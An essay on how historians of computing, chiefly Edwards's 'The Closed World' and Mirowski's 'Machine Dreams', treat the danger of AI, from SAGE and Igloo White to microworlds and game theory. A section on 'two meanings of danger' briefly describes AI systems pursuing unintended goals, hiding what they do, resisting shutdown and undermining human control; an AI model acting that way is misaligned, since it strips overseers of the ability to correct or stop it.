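# How Cold War and science-studies histories of computing treat the danger of AI

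## What do historians of computing mean by the danger of AI?

The history of computing is the study of how people came to build, pay for and use computers. It includes the history of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that seem to need intelligence. Since the early 1990s, a number of academic historians have written the history of AI as a history of institutions, with more pages on air forces, research corporations, planning ministries and economics departments than on inventors or algorithms. Many of them work in science studies, the study of how people, institutions and politics make science and technology, or borrow its methods. When they discuss the danger of AI, they usually mean what people do with the machines, or do because they believe in them. Both they and AI safety researchers constantly use the word "control", but the historians mostly fear that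 somebody will have too much of it, while the safety researchers often fear that the machines might end up beyond anyone's power to correct.

### Historians, engineers and popular writers

Engineers began writing the history of computing before trained historians did. For the early years, the University of Minnesota's *The Early History of the History of Computing* lists an admiring book on the mathematician John von Neumann by his colleague Herman Goldstine, a source book, a volume of essays from a conference at Los Alamos, and "little else". In a 2015 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh described the group photograph from the 1976 Los Alamos conference. Most of the 90 people in it were computer pioneers of the 1940s, and only a handful of trained historians attended.

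Graduate students in history later reversed that ratio, and some of the engineers objected. Haigh was replying to the celebrated computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had lectured at Stanford the year before against "dumbing down" the history of his field. A 2007 paper by Martin Campbell-Kelly had upset Knuth. Campbell-Kelly had sorted the important works on the history of software by approach, and found that technical histories dominated until about 1990 and vanished after 1997. Knuth reads history to see how discoveries happen, including the false starts, and he wanted the technical detail back.

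Haigh answered that the historians were writing about other subjects, such as life insurance offices, punched-card machines, the software business and help-desk staff, rather than simplifying computer science. He also put their choice of subjects down partly to jobs, since history departments hire historians of computing and the people on the hiring committees know no computer science. He knew of no American computer science department that had ever hired someone with a doctorate on the history of the subject. He did agree with Knuth that the technical history of computer science is badly understudied. That gap matters whenever one of these historians turns from who paid for a program to what the program could do.

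Historians of computing ask who paid for a system, what the sponsor wanted, whose work changed, and what ideas about the mind or the enemy went into the design, whereas an engineer writing a memoir tends to ask who had an idea first and how it worked. To answer their questions, the historians read contracts, memoranda, letters and funding records, and some also use other kinds of sources. Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), the best known of these histories, treats films such as *Terminator* and novels such as *Neuromancer* as part of the same history as air defense.

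For AI in particular, the organisers of a Cambridge seminar, Histories of Artificial Intelligence, distinguished retired researchers (Allen Newell, Nils Nilsson), who wrote the intellectual history of their own field, from scholars who studied how the British civil service, the US military and Google used information technology for "hidden economic, ideological and political aims". The word "hidden" suggests a suspicious attitude. Popular books are a third kind of history. Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), still the usual starting point for general readers, is a personal account based on interviews with the founders. Haigh, in another column in Communications of the ACM, attributed the general difference between popular and academic books to editing, since trade publishers choose and rewrite manuscripts for a mass audience and academic presses mostly don't.

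### The Cold War, RAND and cybernetics

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991. *Eindämmung*, Edwards's short German summary of his book, starts with President Truman's announcement in spring 1947 that the United States would support anti-communist forces anywhere in the world. This policy was called containment, and Edwards takes the word literally, as the image of a closed space surrounded by American military power. Nuclear weapons made the policy frightening to carry out. Bombers could arrive within hours and, from the late 1950s, missiles in about half an hour, so commanders wanted machines that could gather warnings faster than clerks could, and military funding followed. The Cache Flush's podcast reading *The Closed World* (2023) opens with a passage in which Edwards wrote that the US armed forces were "the single most important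 driver of digital computer development" from the early 1940s to the early 1960s, even though universities and companies did most of the work.

Much of this thinking happened at RAND, which the US Army Air Forces set up under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to retain civilian scientists who had helped win the war. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the project to December 1945 and its incorporation as an independent body to 14 May 1948. At its offices in Santa Monica, mathematicians and economists worked on how to deter a Soviet attack, for instance by ensuring that enough American bombers would survive a first strike to retaliate. Outsiders came to call such civilian experts defense intellectuals. RAND was also an early home of AI. According to its *Our History*, which presents the institution favorably, RAND researchers built one of the first modern computers in the country,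 the JOHNNIAC, programmed a machine to play chess, tried to simulate ground combat and wrote an early program for translating Russian. When the first scholarly book on AI came out in 1963, six of its 20 chapters had already appeared as RAND reports. None of the historians in this tradition thinks it a coincidence that nuclear strategy and early AI shared an institution, though they differ on what it means.

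Cybernetics began with a gunnery problem. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services. He spent the next few years on what he called an anti-aircraft predictor. If a shell takes twenty seconds to reach its target, a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour moves more than a mile and a half in that time, and the pilot may be swerving on purpose. The gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. Wiener's predictor used the plane's recent track to calculate its most probable position a few moments ahead. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) explains that the predictor's success depended partly on how Wiener imagined the enemy pilot. He treated pilot and aircraft as a single system whose behaviour had statistical regularities. After the war he widened the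 idea into a general science of control and communication in animals, machines and organizations, and in 1948 he named it cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman.

The central concept of cybernetics is feedback, the use of an action's measured result to correct the next action. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off according to the difference, and then measures again. The setting works as a goal, although the device contains only a sensor, a comparator and a switch. Wiener and his colleagues argued in 1943 that purpose in general could be understood in this way, whether in a person reaching for a glass or a torpedo homing in on a ship. Historians have long disagreed about whether that idea was liberating or sinister. The habit of saying that a machine "pursues" something also comes from it, and the phrase needn't imply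 that the machine wishes for anything.

### Two kinds of AI

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, consists of programs that follow written rules. A programmer represents the world in symbols (a chess position, a logical formula, a patient's symptoms) and writes instructions for handling them. A chess program lists the legal moves, works out the replies to each, scores the resulting positions and picks the best move. The expert systems of the 1960s to 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as "if–then" rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, then consider that disease." Such a program can be enormous and can do things its author didn't foresee, but when it goes wrong, someone can in principle find and read the faulty rule.

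A neural network has no such rule to find. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. In training, an algorithm feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, which is feedback again. For current systems, it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a vast table of numbers that does the job, often very well, but how it does so is not written on any line of the table. Today's leading AI models are all neural networks.

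The historian Stephanie Dick, in an essay for Solar Protocol, traces neural networks to attempts in the 1940s and 1950s to simulate the brain's synapses, and remarks that little of that likeness is left. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how neural networks were out of favor for decades, and how the symbolic camp mocked and ostracized the people who worked on them, until spectacular results in image recognition and translation after 2010 reversed the two camps' positions.

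The older books in this tradition appeared when "AI" mostly meant symbolic AI, which matters for reading them, though historians disagree about how much. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a 2023 journal issue on the subject, plays down the technical difference, arguing that the same managerial, military and industrial logics run through both rule-following programs and neural networks. Lindquist (2026), also a historian, objects in *Weird A.I* that the standard histories cast computing as a project of calculation and control, and so lose sight of the aims of the first builders of neural networks, which included intuition, emotion and nonrational thought.

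### Two meanings of danger

The first meaning is danger from command, in which people use machines, or faith in machines, to command, surveil, plan or kill. One example happened in 1979 at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for air and missile attack. According to Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's book, the computers indicated that Soviet submarines had launched missiles, and American defenses started to prepare for retaliation. Officers then found that a training tape was still mounted on one of the drives and that the system had been showing them an exercise. The reviewer's remark that this was four minutes from nuclear war is best read as dramatic colour, because nobody knows what people would have done if the tape had not been found.

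The NORAD computers displayed what was on the tape and had no goals of their own. The danger came from an arrangement people had made, in which a warning on a screen could set nuclear forces moving and left only a few minutes to question it. Computers can do worse harm than this kind of accident even when they work perfectly, as when a police force uses them to track dissidents or an army lets software draw up its target lists.

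The second meaning is loss of control, in which machines pursue ends that nobody chose and people cannot stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It usually starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. In the report's harmless example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward, so training did not favour the one the researchers intended, and there was no written rule they could check to see which one the network had learned.

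Anyone could switch that agent off. According to the report, a catastrophe would also require a system capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble in time. The question is no longer purely speculative, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that current systems, in certain scenarios, use what limited ability they have to undermine control.

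One difference between the two dangers is whether people could end them once everyone involved understood what was happening and wanted it to stop. At NORAD, the alarm ended once the officers understood. People might not be able to stop a system that hides what it is doing and resists shutdown. The remedies also differ, and they can conflict. A method that made AI reliably obedient would go a long way towards solving the second problem, but it would also provide a more effective tool to whoever gives the orders.

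Some cases fall between the two. People might gradually leave so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, even if no machine ever resists them. Much of this would be familiar to a historian of bureaucracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this gradual handover passive loss of control and mostly sets it aside, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both the passive and active kinds as loss of control. The *Consensus* also considers the possibility that people release highly autonomous systems on purpose.

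### The principal authors

In order of the works that matter most for the question of danger:

- 1994: Peter Galison, a historian of physics, published "The Ontology of the Enemy", on Wiener's predictor and the enemy pilot it assumed.
- 1996: Paul N. Edwards published *The Closed World*, on computers, nuclear strategy and theories of mind in Cold War America.
- 1999: N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, published *How We Became Posthuman*, on how scientists and novelists came to think of information as something separate from bodies.
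- 2002: Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, published *Machine Dreams*, on what postwar economics took from the computer and the military.
- 2002: Slava Gerovitch published *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, on cybernetics in the Soviet Union.
- 2010: Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, published *The Cybernetic Brain*, on the British cyberneticians and their odd machines.
- 2011: Eden Medina published *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, on the attempt to manage Chile's economy by computer under Salvador Allende.
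- 2015: David Mindell, an engineer as well as a historian, published *Our Robots, Ourselves*, on why supposedly autonomous machines keep needing people.
- 2016: Benjamin Peters published *How Not to Network a Nation*, on the failure of Soviet plans for a national computer network.
- 2023: Jonnie Penn published "Animo nullius", which compares AI's claim on the mind with settlers' claims on land; his earlier Cambridge dissertation dealt with the origins of AI in the United States.

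## What is the closed-world thesis, and how does it read artificial intelligence?

In *The Closed World*, Edwards argues that the computer and the Cold War shaped each other. The armed forces paid for most of the early machines and had a large say in what engineers built them for. The machines then let American leaders treat the whole planet as one space that a command center could watch and manage. Edwards argues that artificial intelligence developed within this project and came to resemble it. His account of military funding and the early machines is well supported, but his account of AI is an interpretation, and it is much harder to say what evidence would count against it.

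### The sealed globe

Edwards finds the world of the Truman Doctrine closed in three ways. Containment meant holding communism inside a boundary. The capitalist countries needed a barrier of their own against Soviet attack. And the whole globe was closed, because every conflict counted as part of one struggle that nobody could stay out of. General Douglas MacArthur told senators in 1951 that the United States should and could defend every place, and that anyone who said otherwise was already admitting defeat.

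The term "closed world" comes from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, who used it for Shakespeare plays set inside a castle or a walled city, where people try to break in or get out and the typical action is a siege. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards (1995) contrasts it with Northrop Frye's "green world", the forest of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where people wander in and out and magic upsets their plans. Edwards says explicitly that the opposite of a closed world is not an open one. An army can map and patrol an open plain, but law and calculation stop working in Frye's forest. The green world is hard to turn into a defense policy, and Edwards uses it most when he interprets films.

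Edwards uses "closed-world discourse" to mean talk together with the techniques, machines and organizations that make it believable. It includes MacArthur's speech, the Air Force's war plans, the radar stations and the screen on which an officer sees a whole region's air traffic. Computers served both as tools for tracking aircraft and as metaphors for total oversight, and in practice the two roles can be hard to separate. When a White House aide told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the Vietnam War was doomed, McNamara reportedly answered, "Give me something I can put in the computer." Talbott (1997), in *Paul Edwards on the Meaning of the Computer*, takes this story from Edwards's book.

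Nuclear weapons reinforced this closed-world thinking because no general could rehearse a nuclear war. Strategists at RAND worked instead with games, statistics and computer models. Edwards thinks the models came to matter more than the weapons, since the practical aim was to have a scenario in which one's own side won. The models' results looked exact even when the inputs were guesses. Officers watched exercises on the same displays they would use in a war, which helps explain how a training tape at NORAD could pass for an attack in 1979.

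Edwards pairs closed-world discourse with what he calls cyborg discourse, the habit of describing computers as minds and minds as computers. He traces it to wartime engineering as well as to theory. An anti-aircraft gunner or a radio operator was an error-prone part of a larger machine, so psychologists studied this "machine in the middle" of the communications circuit to improve the whole system. Describing the operator in the same terms as the equipment took them some way towards a theory of intelligence that could apply to either. The big military systems needed people who could work as components, and people who thought of themselves as information processors would presumably accept that role more easily.

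The book reached an unusual range of readers. Edwards's *news & publications* lists reviews in Business Week and Technology Review as well as in the American Historical Review and the history of science journal Isis, which ran a one-page review by Pickering (1996). In Westwick's *Selected Bibliography* (1997), Jon Guice welcomed the book as a counterpoint to a literature on computing that was "almost entirely internalist", meaning limited to the machines and their inventors.

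### SAGE

Edwards's main case study for the early years is Whirlwind, a computer that began as a flight simulator. Jay Forrester's group at MIT started work on the simulator for the Navy in 1944, and in 1946 Forrester decided to build a general-purpose digital computer, with flight simulation as only one of its uses. By 1948 his sponsor was threatening to withdraw, and his team hurriedly wrote a fifteen-year, $2 billion plan for using computers in almost every kind of military work, including air defense. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. George Valley, an MIT professor whom the Air Force had asked to rethink air defense, needed a way to calculate the positions and speeds of aircraft from radar signals, and he heard about Whirlwind early in 1950. In Edwards's own account, Forrester looked for a military use for his computer at least as hard as the military looked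 for a computer, which gives Edwards an answer to several later critics.

The result was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radar stations sent coded data to a direction center, a windowless four-story concrete building, where the computer combined them with flight plans and weather reports and showed each aircraft on a schematic map. Operators pointed light guns at the blips, sorted friendly planes from unknown ones and decided what to do. The computer then worked out an interception course and sent it directly to the fighter, which flew itself close to the target unless the pilot overrode it. In 1957 Life magazine assured its readers that this left the operators free for the human judgment of "when and where to fight".

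The first SAGE unit went into service in 1958 and all 23 sectors were running by 1961, at a cost Edwards puts between $5 billion and $12 billion. By then intercontinental missiles had made the system obsolete. It was also easy to jam and never worked very well. Before SAGE, experts thought the best possible air defense would stop no more than 30 percent of attacking aircraft, and against nuclear bombers even 90 percent would have been too few.

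The Air Force put most of the SAGE centers above ground on the bases of Strategic Air Command, its nuclear bomber force, where they would have been among the first targets. Edwards thinks the only possible explanation is that the bombers were going to strike first, so that SAGE would face only a weak and disorganized reply. He may be right about the bombers, since secret doctrine from 1948 allowed for an attack once a Soviet strike looked imminent. But air forces also put buildings on bases because they already own the land, so the choice of sites can't settle the question by itself.

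SAGE succeeded in other ways. IBM earned about $500 million from it in the 1950s and gained expertise that helped it dominate the world computer market in the 1960s. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, credit SAGE with pioneering time-sharing, computer networking, modems and computer graphics. Edwards considers its most important success ideological, because the attempt to build a shield made people feel protected. He cites a magazine feature, which is weak evidence of what the public felt. His case is stronger for the military, which used SAGE as the template for at least 25 more command systems.

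Some of those systems warned of nuclear attack, and the book comes closest to describing a catastrophe caused by machines when it discusses them. The United States and the Soviet Union each used sensors to watch the other's forces and computers to analyze the other's moves almost instantly. Edwards describes the two arsenals as a single, tightly coupled system in which a few mistakes could raise alert levels very quickly. Officers had caught several such mistakes in time. This danger did not depend on the computers being intelligent.

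### Igloo White

The book opens in 1968 at Nakhom Phanom in Thailand, in what was then the largest building in Southeast Asia. From there the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White, which tried to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos to the communist forces in South Vietnam. Aircrews and soldiers had strewn the jungle with sensors shaped like twigs, plants and animal droppings, which detected truck engines, body heat and the smell of urine. A signal appeared on a screen in Thailand as a white "worm" moving across a map grid. IBM computers calculated its speed and direction and sent coordinates to patrolling jets, whose own computers steered them to the right square. The computers in Thailand could also release the bombs. The whole process normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

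Igloo White ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost nearly $1 billion a year. Air Force officials said it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. Even if that figure were true, the operation cost well over $100,000 per truck. In 1971 a Senate report pointed out that the kills claimed for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance planes looked for the wrecks by day and rarely found them. The guerrillas had learned to draw the bombers to the wrong stretch of jungle with recordings of truck engines and bags of urine, and to drive through after the bombs had been dropped. The United States lost three to four hundred aircraft, and the bombing turned 13,000 civilians into refugees. In 1972 the communists mounted a major offensive inside South Vietnam with tanks and artillery, which the barrier was meant to stop.

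The official count was plainly wrong, but Edwards doesn't supply a correct one. His 1995 essay relies on two books about the war, one of them subtitled *The War We Couldn't Lose and How We Did*. The arrival of the tanks shows that some traffic got through the barrier, but not how much. His main point would hold even if the figures changed considerably. From the control room, a tape recording of a truck could look the same as a truck. The Air Force had built a system that reported success by its own measures, and officials kept believing those reports, or at least repeating them, when outsiders contradicted them.

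Edwards therefore sees the harm as coming from leaders who act as if computers gave them perfect control, not from computers actually providing it. In a passage that Talbott quotes, Edwards calls the automatic control that SAGE promised "largely an illusion" and compares the closed world to a leaky container that people kept patching.

### Paying for AI

The economist Kenneth Flamm, whose estimate Edwards uses, put US government spending on computer research in 1950 at $15 million to $20 million and industry's at less than $5 million. AI had its own patron in the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which opened an office for information processing in 1962. The career of the office's first head, J. C. R. Licklider, illustrates almost all of Edwards's thesis. He was an experimental psychologist who spent the Second World War at Harvard studying how people work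 with machines, took part in the study that led to SAGE, and in 1960 published his hope that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". Two years later he was distributing Pentagon money, though Roland and Shiman, who also tell his story, remark that he was no militarist.

Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory before moving into the social sciences, objected from experience. In 1997 he wrote that if AI in those decades was a servant of the military, it "enjoyed a wildly indulgent master" (quoted in Boston Review, 2024). A foundation with ties to nuclear weapons research paid for his first five years of graduate school, and the military stipends also covered months in which he read a great deal of phenomenology and literary theory alongside his technical work. According to Agre, the funding agencies gave the big AI labs very little detailed direction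 for more than twenty years.

This refutes the idea that generals dictated research topics, but Edwards's argument doesn't depend on that idea. It does less damage to the idea of a shared discourse, which Agre accepted. He thought the labs got so much freedom because they and their funders already saw the world in much the same way. Boston Review makes the same point against him, asking why AI produced so few radical innovations if the researchers were really that free.

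But if obedient labs and free labs both show the military's influence, this defense leaves it unclear what a lab without that influence would look like. One test would be to look at AI groups in other countries that had civilian funding, but Edwards's cases are all American. If those groups built much the same programs, military patronage would explain less than he thinks. For more recent decades, there is at least documentary evidence. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, which show what it said it wanted from AI researchers. They describe this funding as "enlistment".

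### Microworlds

The strongest part of Edwards's case about AI concerns the microworld, a small artificial domain whose contents the programmer can list completely. The most famous example is SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 that answered questions and carried out commands, typed in English, about colored blocks on a screen. The user could tell it to put a pyramid on the big red cube, or ask for the color of the biggest cylinder that wasn't on the table. To answer, a program has to go through its list of cylinders, drop the ones on the table, find the biggest of the rest and look up its color. It can get the answer exactly right because the list is complete. No block is ever broken, hidden or somebody else's property, and nobody brings in a new one.

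Researchers described this approach openly to their sponsor. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* has a section called "Narrative, Micro-Worlds, and Understanding", and its first listed practical goal is a machine that can handle physical objects by sight.

A SAGE computer also kept a list. It recorded each aircraft's position, speed and label as friendly or unknown, and officers made their decisions from it. The computers of Igloo White did the same with suspected trucks. A program that reasons perfectly about every block on a table is therefore a small model of what a commander would like to have for every bomber in the sky. Early AI, in Edwards's words as Talbott quotes them, "constructed minds as miniature closed worlds", and he thought that electronic battlefields were the kind of war that suits such minds. The Pentagon would find this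 work congenial without having to request it, because both the military and AI researchers assumed that a good enough list captures what matters about a situation.

Microworlds do resemble the closed world of Cold War strategy, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, and researchers had other reasons to like microworlds. Computers were limited, and scientists in every field simplify. MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* names children's stories alongside blocks as the laboratory's main experimental worlds, and says both suit the study of common sense better than puzzles and games do. Children's stories have no obvious military use. Talbott, who admired Edwards's book, thought it also started the story too late. Mathematicians and logicians had been building self-contained abstract worlds long before the Cold War, and people had grown used to living among abstractions without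 military influence. Edwards could reply that the Cold War built those habits into physical systems and funded them on a scale no university could match. That seems right, but he would be conceding that the shape of early AI may owe more to logic than to containment.

Philosophers reached a similar verdict on microworlds for different reasons. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) recounts that Haugeland, who discussed SHRDLU in a 1985 book on AI, was extremely unimpressed by it. He thought that people who dwelt on the program's particular shortcomings were missing a more fundamental limitation. Philosophers like Haugeland see skill that depends on a sealed domain as a dead end in research, while Edwards sees it as dangerous when an official assumes that it will carry over to Laos.

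The contrast between closed and open worlds is still in use, though the programs that inspired it are gone. AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, an introduction to a conversation with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, says that machine learning does relatively well on "closed-world data" and badly in open environments, although that line is harder to draw for a language model trained on a large share of everything people have written. The "world models" that leading labs now pursue differ from microworlds. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares them to a snow globe that the system carries inside itself. A microworld is a toy environment in which people place a program, whereas a world model is the program's own picture of its environment, which may well be the real world.

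### Star Wars and Strategic Computing

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a space-based defense against nuclear missiles that was soon nicknamed Star Wars. Edwards sees it as a repeat of SAGE, with central computers directing the weapons of a protective shield, and he is again mainly interested in what the idea did for people. He writes that most scientists dismissed SDI as unworkable, but the public liked it anyway. It also took the political initiative away from the Nuclear Freeze movement, which had been threatening Reagan's revival of the Cold War. SDI is better evidence than SAGE that such a project can succeed as ideology, because nobody ever built the shield and the public was responding to a speech and some drawings.

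Edwards also expected SDI to channel vast sums into computer research, and he described DARPA's Strategic Computing program, announced the same autumn, as related to SDI. Many computer scientists suspected the same, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s, opposed aspects of both plans.

Roland and Shiman found no evidence for the relationship that these critics feared. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, distrusted SDI and gave up $400 million and a semiconductor project to get it out of his agency. Reagan protected SDI from the budget cuts of the mid-1980s, so they fell harder on programs like Strategic Computing. Some SDI money did reach the program later, including $3.8 million for computing infrastructure in 1988. So both plans belonged to the Reagan arms build-up, but they had rather little engineering in common. The historians had no obvious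 reason to be kind to DARPA. The agency had commissioned their study, fought them over control of the text and then withdrew its support. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former employees than from the agency.

Strategic Computing, DARPA's program to create machine intelligence, ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1,000,417,775.68 by the agency's own accounts. DARPA meant to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together, then combine them into systems the armed services would want. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, it planned robotic vehicles for the Army, software for managing battles for the Navy, and a cockpit aid called the "pilot's associate" for the Air Force.

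The program never achieved machine intelligence. Researchers could not combine the parts of their expert systems into one general system, and no vision program could reliably turn camera data into a usable picture of what lay ahead. DARPA cancelled the robotic land vehicle, and the pilot's associate was still not in operational use at the end of the decade. After 1988 the agency stopped publishing annual reports on the program and quietly moved its effort into high-performance computing. But the work on speech recognition and natural language met or beat the goals set in 1983, and the program helped make massively parallel computers practical. A logistics planner called DART was so useful to American forces in the 1991 Gulf War that, by some accounts, it justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the program.

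Some of this fits Edwards's account of microworlds fairly well. Planning software did best, and a logistics planner works from the army's own lists of cargo, ships and aircraft. The land vehicle had to cope with whatever was on the road. Speech recognition is the exception, because there is no complete list of what speakers may say, although a researcher can narrow the task.

The harder challenge to Edwards's thesis is about causes. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "went where the technology allowed it to go". Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to fund a research community that was short of money, and Cooper added the military applications because Congress and the services would pay for those. Forrester had done much the same with Whirlwind in 1948, so Edwards can fairly say that he never thought the military simply dictated to passive engineers. He can also say that his subject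 is what people wanted from computers and believed about them. But then his thesis explains why the Pentagon asked for a vehicle that drove itself and says very little about why it didn't get one. A historian who wants to judge how dangerous a technology is needs to explain both.

Edwards makes his strongest claim for military influence about the two decades up to the early 1960s. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that thirty years later, Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI. The military still had some influence, since the Web ran on networks that had grown out of ARPA's own, but those networks don't fit the idea of a closed world well because they had no center from which anybody could command them.

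### Computers that take over

Edwards argues that fiction about thinking machines helped people make sense of real military systems, which in turn made the fiction believable. According to Tech Monitor, the films he uses in his argument include *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defense computer takes control of the world. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenage hacker who thinks he is playing a game leads a military computer to the edge of nuclear war. The plot draws on real break-ins and NORAD failures, and the command room under a mountain reminds Edwards of the surveillance center in Thailand. In *2010* (1984), HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*, turns out to have been mentally ill and is cured.

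Edwards gives most space to *The Terminator* (1984). Skynet, a computer the Americans built to run their nuclear forces, "got smart", decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. The surviving humans live underground and fight its robots, which send a cyborg back to 1984 to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. Edwards notices how little nature there is in the film. Nearly everything happens at night, indoors, in cars or in alleys. The two exceptions are a short rest in some woods and the last scene, in which the heroine drives towards the mountains, and he reads both as glimpses of the green world. The cyborg is a caricature of the ideal soldier, who follows orders without sleep or pity. Reese, the man sent to stop it, has become nearly as hard, and the heroine has to as well. Edwards reads the killer robot as both the enemy and a portrait of what the Cold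 War was doing to people.

This reading is good but incomplete. Skynet can destroy the world only if people connect it to everything and it forms a purpose of its own that they can't override. Edwards writes a great deal about the connecting, which had been going on since SAGE. But he treats the machine's independent purpose as a symbol, and never asks whether an engineer could build such a machine, by accident or otherwise. That was a reasonable choice for a historian in 1995, when no computer came anywhere near it. Still, the origins of a fear don't show whether it is justified. We can't learn what a capable machine would do from the fact that *The Terminator* drew on Reagan's speeches and NORAD's failures.

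Towards the end of the essay, Edwards asks, "Who will stop the next generation of Terminators?" His worry is about people who enter an artificial world with military origins and then cannot or will not leave it.

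## How did economics at RAND come to treat people as machines?

In Edwards's history, gunners and radar operators came to look like machine parts because they worked inside machines. Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2001) argues that after the war, American economists began to describe everybody this way, including people who were only shopping or voting. In Mirowski's account, they got the idea from mathematicians and engineers working for the armed forces, many of them at RAND. They kept the perfectly rational individual of the older theory and gave him some features of a computer, but paid little attention to what computers can't do.

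Mirowski, an economist, had already argued that economics copies the natural sciences. In his account, the economists of the 1870s borrowed physicists' mathematics of energy and replaced potential energy with "utility", roughly a person's satisfaction. After 1940 the computer replaced physics as the model for economics.

### The cyborg sciences

A cyborg, short for cybernetic organism, is a living thing with machine parts. Mirowski uses "cyborg sciences" for the wartime and postwar fields that mixed people and machines in this way. Healy, in *Philip Mirowski's Machine Dreams*, names computer science, AI, game theory and operations research (the mathematics of running military and industrial operations) among them, and sets out the five marks that Mirowski gives them:

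- The computer is the model for everything. It serves as a metaphor, as a research tool and as the thing researchers build.
- The line between people and things, or society and nature, blurs.
- The line between reality and simulation blurs too. In war games, people first played each other, then they played through a computer, and in the end programs played programs.
- Ideas of order and disorder come from thermodynamics, the physics of heat. Researchers describe information with the mathematics of entropy, and life as resistance to decay.
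- Information, memory and computation become physical concepts that can explain things in natural science.

The marks fit some fields better than others. Thermodynamics, for example, is much harder to find in game theory than in communications engineering.

### Von Neumann's three stages

The hero of Mirowski's book is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb, the digital computer and game theory. Mirowski expects historians to eventually regard him as the most important figure in twentieth-century economics. He divides von Neumann's thought into three stages.

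Von Neumann began with mathematical logic. His 1925 dissertation put all of set theory on a single page of axioms, according to The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*. Many mathematicians then hoped to derive all of mathematics from such axioms, until Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. In his second stage, von Neumann turned to economics, with a 1937 model of an expanding economy and, in 1944, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the third stage, his last decade, he worked on the theory of automata. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between internal states by fixed rules, depending on its input. Von Neumann wanted to know what such machines could do, including whether they could build copies of themselves.

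The stages overlap somewhat. Von Neumann published his first theory of parlor games in 1928, during the first stage, but its subject belongs to the second.

### A decision as a rule

A small example shows what the second stage offered a military sponsor. A defender can guard only one of two sites, north and south, and an attacker can strike only one. A strike does 4 units of damage to an unguarded north site, 2 to an unguarded south site, and none to a guarded site. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

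| Damage | Attacker strikes north | Attacker strikes south |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards north | 0 | 2 |
| Defender guards south | 4 | 0 |

If the defender always guards the more valuable north, the attacker will notice and strike south every time, doing 2 damage. Always guarding south is worse, because the attacker can then do 4 damage in the north. So the defender should choose at random, guarding north with some probability p. A strike on the north then does 4(1 − p) damage on average, and a strike on the south does 2p. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal. Setting 4(1 − p) = 2p gives p = 2/3, and the expected damage is 4/3 wherever the attacker strikes.

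The attacker can make the same calculation. If he strikes north with probability q, the expected damage is 2(1 − q) when the defender guards north and 4q when the defender guards south. These are equal at q = 1/3, which again gives 4/3. Surprisingly, the attacker should usually strike the less valuable target, because the defender is usually guarding the other one. The defender can keep the average damage from exceeding 4/3, and the attacker can keep it from falling below 4/3, so neither can do better against a competent opponent. In 1928 von Neumann proved that every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value of this kind.

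The defender can now decide by rolling a die, guarding the north on 1 to 4 and the south on 5 or 6. A clerk could follow this rule, as could a computer with a source of random numbers, without courage, experience or any opinion about the enemy. Somebody had already made all the judgments when drawing up the table, by deciding that the north was worth exactly twice as much as the south and that the two sides had no interest in common.

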